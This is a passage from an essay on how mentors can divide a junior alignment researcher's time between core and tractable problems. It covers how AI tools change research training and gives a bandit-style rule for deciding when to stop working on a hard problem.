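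He had told Bird Concept and colleagues that he hoped to work up to topics such as "mild optimization", roughly an AI that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* could count as a step in that direction. The METR paper is valuable for other reasons, and someone who has produced one measurement that the whole field uses has good reason to produce another. That would be a sensible choice for him, but if many researchers make it, the field can end up with few experienced people working on its core problems.

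### When an AI can finish the project

Much of this advice dates from a time when a beginner had to write her own code. AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs and have proved major theorems. The graduate might describe the grid world to one of them and have a working detector the same day, without having learned much about detectors or research.

AI weakens one of the main attractions of tractable work, the record it leaves. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, argues that a new theorem or a polished thesis no longer shows, by itself, that its author has become a mathematician. This holds even for students who never use AI, because a reader usually can't tell from the finished work whether they used it.

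In the hiring example, a result on a tractable problem made the employer 73% confident that the applicant was able. If AI tools raise an able researcher's chance of a result from 80% to 90%, and a weak one's from 30% to 70%, a result makes the employer only 56% confident. That is below the 60% the employer requires, so the graduate could finish her project and still not get the job. This would shrink the disadvantage of core work, even though core work would be no easier to judge.

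AI tools may also use up good training problems. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes Tao's recent worry that people are mining fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". According to Tao, even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. A mentor who has saved a small problem for a newcomer may find that someone has solved it with AI before the newcomer arrives. The newcomer could still learn from solving it, but wouldn't get a publication.

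AFFINE's organisers want beginners to practise finding the right question instead, since they expect AI to take over well-specified problems first. They quote Abram Demski as saying that a recent model had passed a tipping point and let him "just keep going and keep making progress". The organisers think that, as things stand, people will hand much of the work on aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems. Even if those systems are trustworthy, the organisers expect them to miss the philosophical subtleties, so progress would depend on the few people who understand the problem well enough to ask for the right thing.

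If they are right, a month of trying to state the vault problem better would be closer to the graduate's future job than two years of detector projects.

But the organisers also write that it is very difficult to evaluate cognitive work that you couldn't do yourself, which is a reason to doubt this plan. Suppose an AI gives the graduate a forty-page proposed solution to the vault problem. To find a flaw in it, she would have to know how a proof goes wrong, or how an experiment can give a high score for a bad reason. People mostly learn that by finishing their own proofs and experiments and then finding out what was wrong with them. Framing good questions may become the scarce skill, but she will have trouble recognising good answers if she has never worked any out herself.

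Koberda makes much the same point about mathematics. Getting sophisticated work out of an AI may take little expertise, but finding a subtle mistake in it can take years of training. He thinks mathematicians need enough technical skill of their own to tell a conceptual obstacle from a technical one and to reject bad suggestions from people or machines, but they don't need to be virtuosos or carry out every difficult argument unaided. In his account, people form this judgment through something like an apprenticeship, by seeing examples, talking to more experienced people and learning from failed attempts. A formal computer check doesn't replace this judgment, because it shows that a statement follows from its assumptions but not whether it was the right statement to prove, which is often the main question in alignment.

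Nobody knows how many projects a person must finish by hand to reach that point. AFFINE could reply that a few are enough, or that newcomers can learn the technical skills from solved problems and coursework while spending their research time on framing. That may be true for a strong mathematics graduate, but it is less likely for someone who has never run an experiment and will have to judge thousands of them.

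The reason for giving a beginner tractable work has therefore changed somewhat. The detector is worth less now, but what the graduate can learn from building it is worth as much as before, provided she does learn it. In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao similarly described training researchers as an unstated goal of any research project. A mentor who still judges a fellowship mainly by its papers may now not notice when a project produces a good paper but teaches the fellow nothing.

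He could ask her to build the first detector without AI help and use as much as she likes on the next ten. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the training of mathematicians, recommends that students set aside time to work on their own even when AI is available. With AI on the later projects, she could see many more results in twelve weeks than the 28 she might manage alone. She would also choose far more small problems, though she wouldn't learn any sooner whether a large one had been worth choosing. This practice would suit someone who means to turn to the core later, because she would spend less time typing and more time deciding what to try.

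Mentors would then need another way to assess what she has learned. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes that universities test mathematical judgment directly. An examiner might give a student a flawed proof and ask for the first serious gap, or remove an assumption from a theorem and ask what no longer holds. In an oral exam, the student might explain why a definition is natural or what she would try next.

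An employer in alignment could set the same kind of test with a proposal for safe AI. For someone who had spent her fellowship on the core, this would be fairer than being judged on a list of papers. After twelve weeks of breaking her own ideas about the vault, she might find the gap in the proposal faster than anyone who had been building detectors. She would probably have more trouble saying what to try next, since nothing she tried had worked.

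## Dividing a junior's time and deciding when to stop

If the graduate could start her ten weeks again, her mentor could give her only the vault problem, hold it back until she had finished a few easier projects, or let her attempt it alongside one of them.

### Three ways to divide her time

If she works only on the vault problem, she still faces all five risks, from getting stuck to becoming discouraged. But she can keep the whole problem in mind for weeks, without being distracted by a half-built detector.

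A programme can ease the last of those risks. About a month after the AFFINE seminar, participants rated its long-term effect on their mental state at 8.1 out of 10, according to *AFFINE a retrospective*. So working on the core needn't make people miserable. But the participants were there for only a month, had no duty to produce anything, and had four staff members looking after their wellbeing.

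Starting with tractable work reduces all five risks in her first year or two. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* recommends first projects that take one or two months, rather than six or more, and that senior researchers or the community have approved. The main danger is that she never turns to the vault problem. If she does turn to it later, she may get just as stuck and still have little to show for a year's work. But she would have a record by then, so in the hiring example a fruitless year would hardly hurt her.

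Her third option is to do a tractable side project alongside her attempt on the core. Benson-Tilsen suggests something like this when he tells people to balance the core with more legible work. If she spent half of each week on the grid world, she would get regular practice at experiments, something to show an employer and a few good days when the vault problem is going badly. She could still get stuck on the vault problem, and she wouldn't find out any sooner whether it had been a good choice.

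Some theory mentors already offer work that she could combine in this way. Most fellows at the Alignment Research Center take on several projects, and the work is mainly theoretical. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for applicants, says a smaller number of projects may involve implementing a proposed algorithm to see how well it performs. Abram Demski mainly studies when one agent can justifiably trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski* also describes a more speculative line of work, in which he guesses what practical advice will eventually come from that theory and looks for machine-learning research that could start now. A fellow with a side project of this kind would find it easier to return to the core problem.

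The side project may gradually take over. On any given afternoon, the graduate can probably improve her detector but probably not her understanding of the vault, so she will keep choosing the detector unless she protects time for the vault. Collaborators and conference deadlines give her more reason to work on the detector. The mathematician Michael Atiyah advised young colleagues to manage how much they get sidetracked from a big problem, according to Scientific American's *Advice to a Young Mathematician*. Her mentor could help by reserving fixed days for the core problem and choosing a side project with a definite end.

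### A rule for stopping

If she attempts the core, someone has to decide when she has tried long enough. Jeremy Gillen told Bird Concept and colleagues that Nate Soares had advised the MIRI team to pursue whatever source of hope felt most real. That advice may help someone choose a direction, but it doesn't include a time limit, and people can stay hopeful for years.

A simple model can give a date. Let p be the chance that the problem is within her reach, and suppose that if it is, a foothold appears at a rate of λ per week. If she has worked for t weeks without one, either the problem is within reach and she has been unlucky, or it was never within reach. The chance that it is within reach is then

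p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

This starts at p and falls every week. She should stop when

λ × (that chance) × V < c,

where V is the value of a foothold and c is the value of a week spent on the best alternative.

Economists use models of this family to study research and investment. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, gave the standard treatment of the case where several people explore at once. Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, applied the same updating to an investor funding a start-up that hasn't yet succeeded. They explain that looking one step ahead is enough because the prospects only get worse until a success comes, so if the next week isn't worthwhile, no later week will be either.

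In an invented example, the problem has a 30% chance of being within the graduate's reach. λ is 0.15, so if the problem is within reach, she takes just under seven weeks on average to find a foothold. Setting c to 1 expresses everything in weeks of work on detectors. One mentor thinks a foothold is worth 40 such weeks, and another thinks it is worth 200.

| Weeks without a foothold | Chance the problem is within reach | Value of another week if V = 40 | Value of another week if V = 200 |
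|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 17 | 3% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Solving for the moment when another week is worth exactly c gives

t = (1/λ) × ln[p(λV − c) / ((1 − p)c)].

The first mentor would tell her to stop after about 5 weeks and the second after about 17. In week six they would give her opposite advice, even though they agree about her chances and both have judged her progress correctly. They disagree only about how much the core matters, and nothing that happens during the fellowship is likely to settle that.

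The length of the programme may settle the question for them. A ten-week fellowship ends before the second mentor's stopping date, and any mentor who values a foothold at more than about 76 weeks would keep her on the problem to the end. After that, she needs a funder to continue. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) presents a model in which investors stop funding an uncertain research project earlier than would be best, even when they can see how the researcher spends the money. The second mentor might reasonably fear that her funding would also stop too early.

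He should also ask whose benefit V measures. A foothold might be worth 200 weeks of detector work to the world but only 20 to the graduate's own career. With these odds, a foothold must be worth at least 22 weeks for even the first week to be worthwhile, so on career grounds alone she shouldn't begin. She may still want to try for the sake of others, but her mentor shouldn't make that choice for her by telling her only the larger number.

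The rule counts weeks of work on the core, which matters if she has a side project. If she worked half-time for ten weeks, she would put five weeks into the vault problem and have a 16% chance of finding a foothold, compared with 23% if she worked on it full-time. Halving her time would therefore reduce her chance by only about a third. The 16% is probably too high, because getting back into a hard problem takes time, and she might find the foothold too late to use it. Still, the first mentor wanted her to spend only five weeks on the core, and this arrangement gives her those weeks and a detector.

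Her mentor needs to know how she divides her time. Bergemann and Hege describe an entrepreneur who secretly diverts an investor's money. The entrepreneur knows that the lack of success means little, while the investor takes it as bad news about the project. Similarly, if the graduate has been spending four days a week on the detector without telling her mentor, the mentor will give up on the vault problem too soon. If the detector becomes her main work after she has put in the agreed five weeks on the core, she is following the first mentor's rule.

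### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out what she learns while working on the vault problem. If each week on it teaches her something worth half a week of detector work, whether or not she finds a foothold, the first mentor should let her continue for about ten weeks instead of five. But c has to include the skills she would gain from detector work, so an advocate of core work can't count only the training from the vault problem.

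It also leaves out whatever a foothold makes possible later, unless V includes it. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models in which a good option keeps producing successes after the first. In these models, it makes sense to continue somewhat past the point where the next step's expected benefit alone justifies the effort, because the first success reveals that more will follow. A mentor who sets V at the value of one publishable question will therefore stop the junior too early if that question could start a line of research.

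A larger problem is that nobody knows λ. Suppose that if the problem is within her reach, λ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, which still averages 0.15. The first mentor should now stop her after about three and a half weeks, because a fast foothold would probably have appeared by then. The second mentor's date hardly changes. A third mentor, who valued a foothold at 1,000 weeks, would move the stopping date from about week 28 to about week 47, since a slow foothold could still appear. So allowing for uncertainty about λ can widen the gap between mentors' stopping dates.

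Real uncertainty is probably wider than this. Thomas Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that he thinks problem difficulty roughly follows a power law, which would make some problems far harder than most. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefit should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same benefit, so going from ten weeks to twenty would help about as much as going from five to ten. She would still have less and less reason to continue, but the decline would be much slower than in the table.

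The rule also treats the vault problem as a single task, but the graduate tries one idea after another. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who must spend resources to think up each approach. An approach may fail because it is flawed or because the problem is hard. When the difficulty is known, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it.

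When a solver doesn't know how hard a problem is, she should sometimes return to an approach she dropped. If her second approach fails too, she has more reason to think the problem is hard, and even a good approach to a hard problem can easily fail at first. Her first approach is then more likely to be sound than it seemed when she dropped it. In one of Wu's examples, the solver spends equal time on two approaches, then returns to both briefly before trying a third.

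Advocates of core work might welcome Wu's conclusion that, if even the hard version of the problem can be solved, his solver never stops producing new approaches. After enough failures, she concludes that all her old ideas were flawed. Their failure is then no evidence of how hard the problem is, so she becomes hopeful again. But unlike Wu's solver, the graduate could be building detectors instead. The graduate also can't assume that she is able to solve the problem, and when Wu allows the hard version to be impossible, his solver eventually stops looking for new ideas.

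These complications are too large for the rule to give her a reliable date. It is more useful as a reason for her and her mentor to write down p, λ and V before she starts, when neither is tired or attached to an idea, so that they can see which number they disagree about.

### What a mentor can do

The advice on mentoring comes from people's accounts of what helped or hurt them, and no trial has compared one practice with another. The figures are also self-reported. In a MATS survey, the median fellow said that having a research manager had helped them accomplish 10% more. That estimate may be right, but there was no comparison group of fellows without a manager.

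Short weekly meetings, like those Demski and the Alignment Research Center offer, are the easiest practice to copy, and would have prevented the MIRI team's five-week gaps. The leader of another MATS theory group, which studies how agents model and influence each other, expects to come in about two days a week.

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes a junior who is doing very well as having too many results to discuss in 30 or even 60 minutes. The graduate may bring only one counterexample to these meetings, but her mentor can still tell her whether the idea behind it deserves another week, which is the judgment she most needs from someone else.

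A mentor may have to push his mentee to move on. Wu also studies an entrepreneur who bears the cost of finding each new approach but shares the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few. A mentee whose mentor gets much of the credit is in a similar position. Her mentor could make switching easier by helping her think of the next approach, or he could give her more of the credit.

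Meetings work better if a junior hasn't committed to one problem on the first day. In a London theory group at MATS, the mentor discusses a few projects with each fellow, gives them time to try each problem, and expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week. That reduces the risk of getting stuck, because fellows can choose a problem they have already found a way to work on. It may also favour the easiest problem on the list, so a mentor who cares about the core of alignment should make sure every option involves it.

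Each time she drops a direction, she should write a page or two explaining what the idea was, where it failed and what would have to change for it to work, so that she learns more from it than Kwa felt his team did. The write-up would also give her practice in writing and something to show, and she will need it herself if Wu is right that solvers should sometimes return to old approaches.

boristhebrave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, did this after a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. He published the abandoned projects that still had something to say, even where the results were mostly negative. At the Alignment Research Center, finding a counterexample to a proposed algorithm can be a project in its own right, so a fellow there can finish something by showing that an idea fails.

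Sharing failures could also save other people's time, though it has a drawback in theory. Keller and colleagues found that when people can learn from each other's attempts, each explores too little and leaves the work to the others. This seems a minor worry for the vault problem, since so few people are working on it.

A more experienced researcher could help with several of these problems. Kwa wished his team had included one, and when he left MIRI he looked for collaborators with a doctorate in a field related to computer science or two papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Such a person might recognise a dead end sooner and show the others how to turn an idea into a small, definite question. They might also know which old papers to read. Gillen admitted that the team sometimes neglected earlier work, but he also lost time on irrelevant papers.

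Outside criticism takes less time and helps most near the start of a project, but the MIRI team heard Buck Shlegeris's objections only late in its own. Demski's group meetings may include outside collaborators. According to MATS, a typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center spends about a quarter of their time working with other people or learning about those people's research, and the Center encourages fellows to consult outside experts.

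One good objection can change the stopping date more than several weeks of failure. If a critic persuades the graduate in the first week that the problem has a 10% chance of being within reach instead of 30%, the first mentor should tell her not to start, and the second should cut his limit from 17 weeks to about 8. Critics can be wrong, and every new line of research looks unpromising to someone, so the mentor should ask for reasons that can be checked, preferably from more than one person.

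Mentors disagree most about how explicit to be. Benson-Tilsen advises giving very motivated mentees firm but extremely abstract guidance, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied methods rather than saying where to put a foot. He wants mentees to find new ways of thinking and not to defer to anyone on the key questions. Peter Barnett, another member of the MIRI team, guessed that Soares had held back the project's real goal for similar reasons, either to test the team's research taste or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett saw some merit in the test but would have liked Soares to be explicit about it. He added that people will sometimes do things if you tell them to.

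Benson-Tilsen's advice makes sense for the research itself, where the mentor doesn't know the answer either, but it is a poor reason to be vague about what he does know. He can let the graduate work out her own approach to the vault and still tell her on the first day that he sees a 30% chance that the problem is within her reach, that most people in her place find no foothold in ten weeks, and that he will ask her in week five whether she wants to stop. If he is only lukewarm about her side project, he should tell her that too, before she spends months on it.
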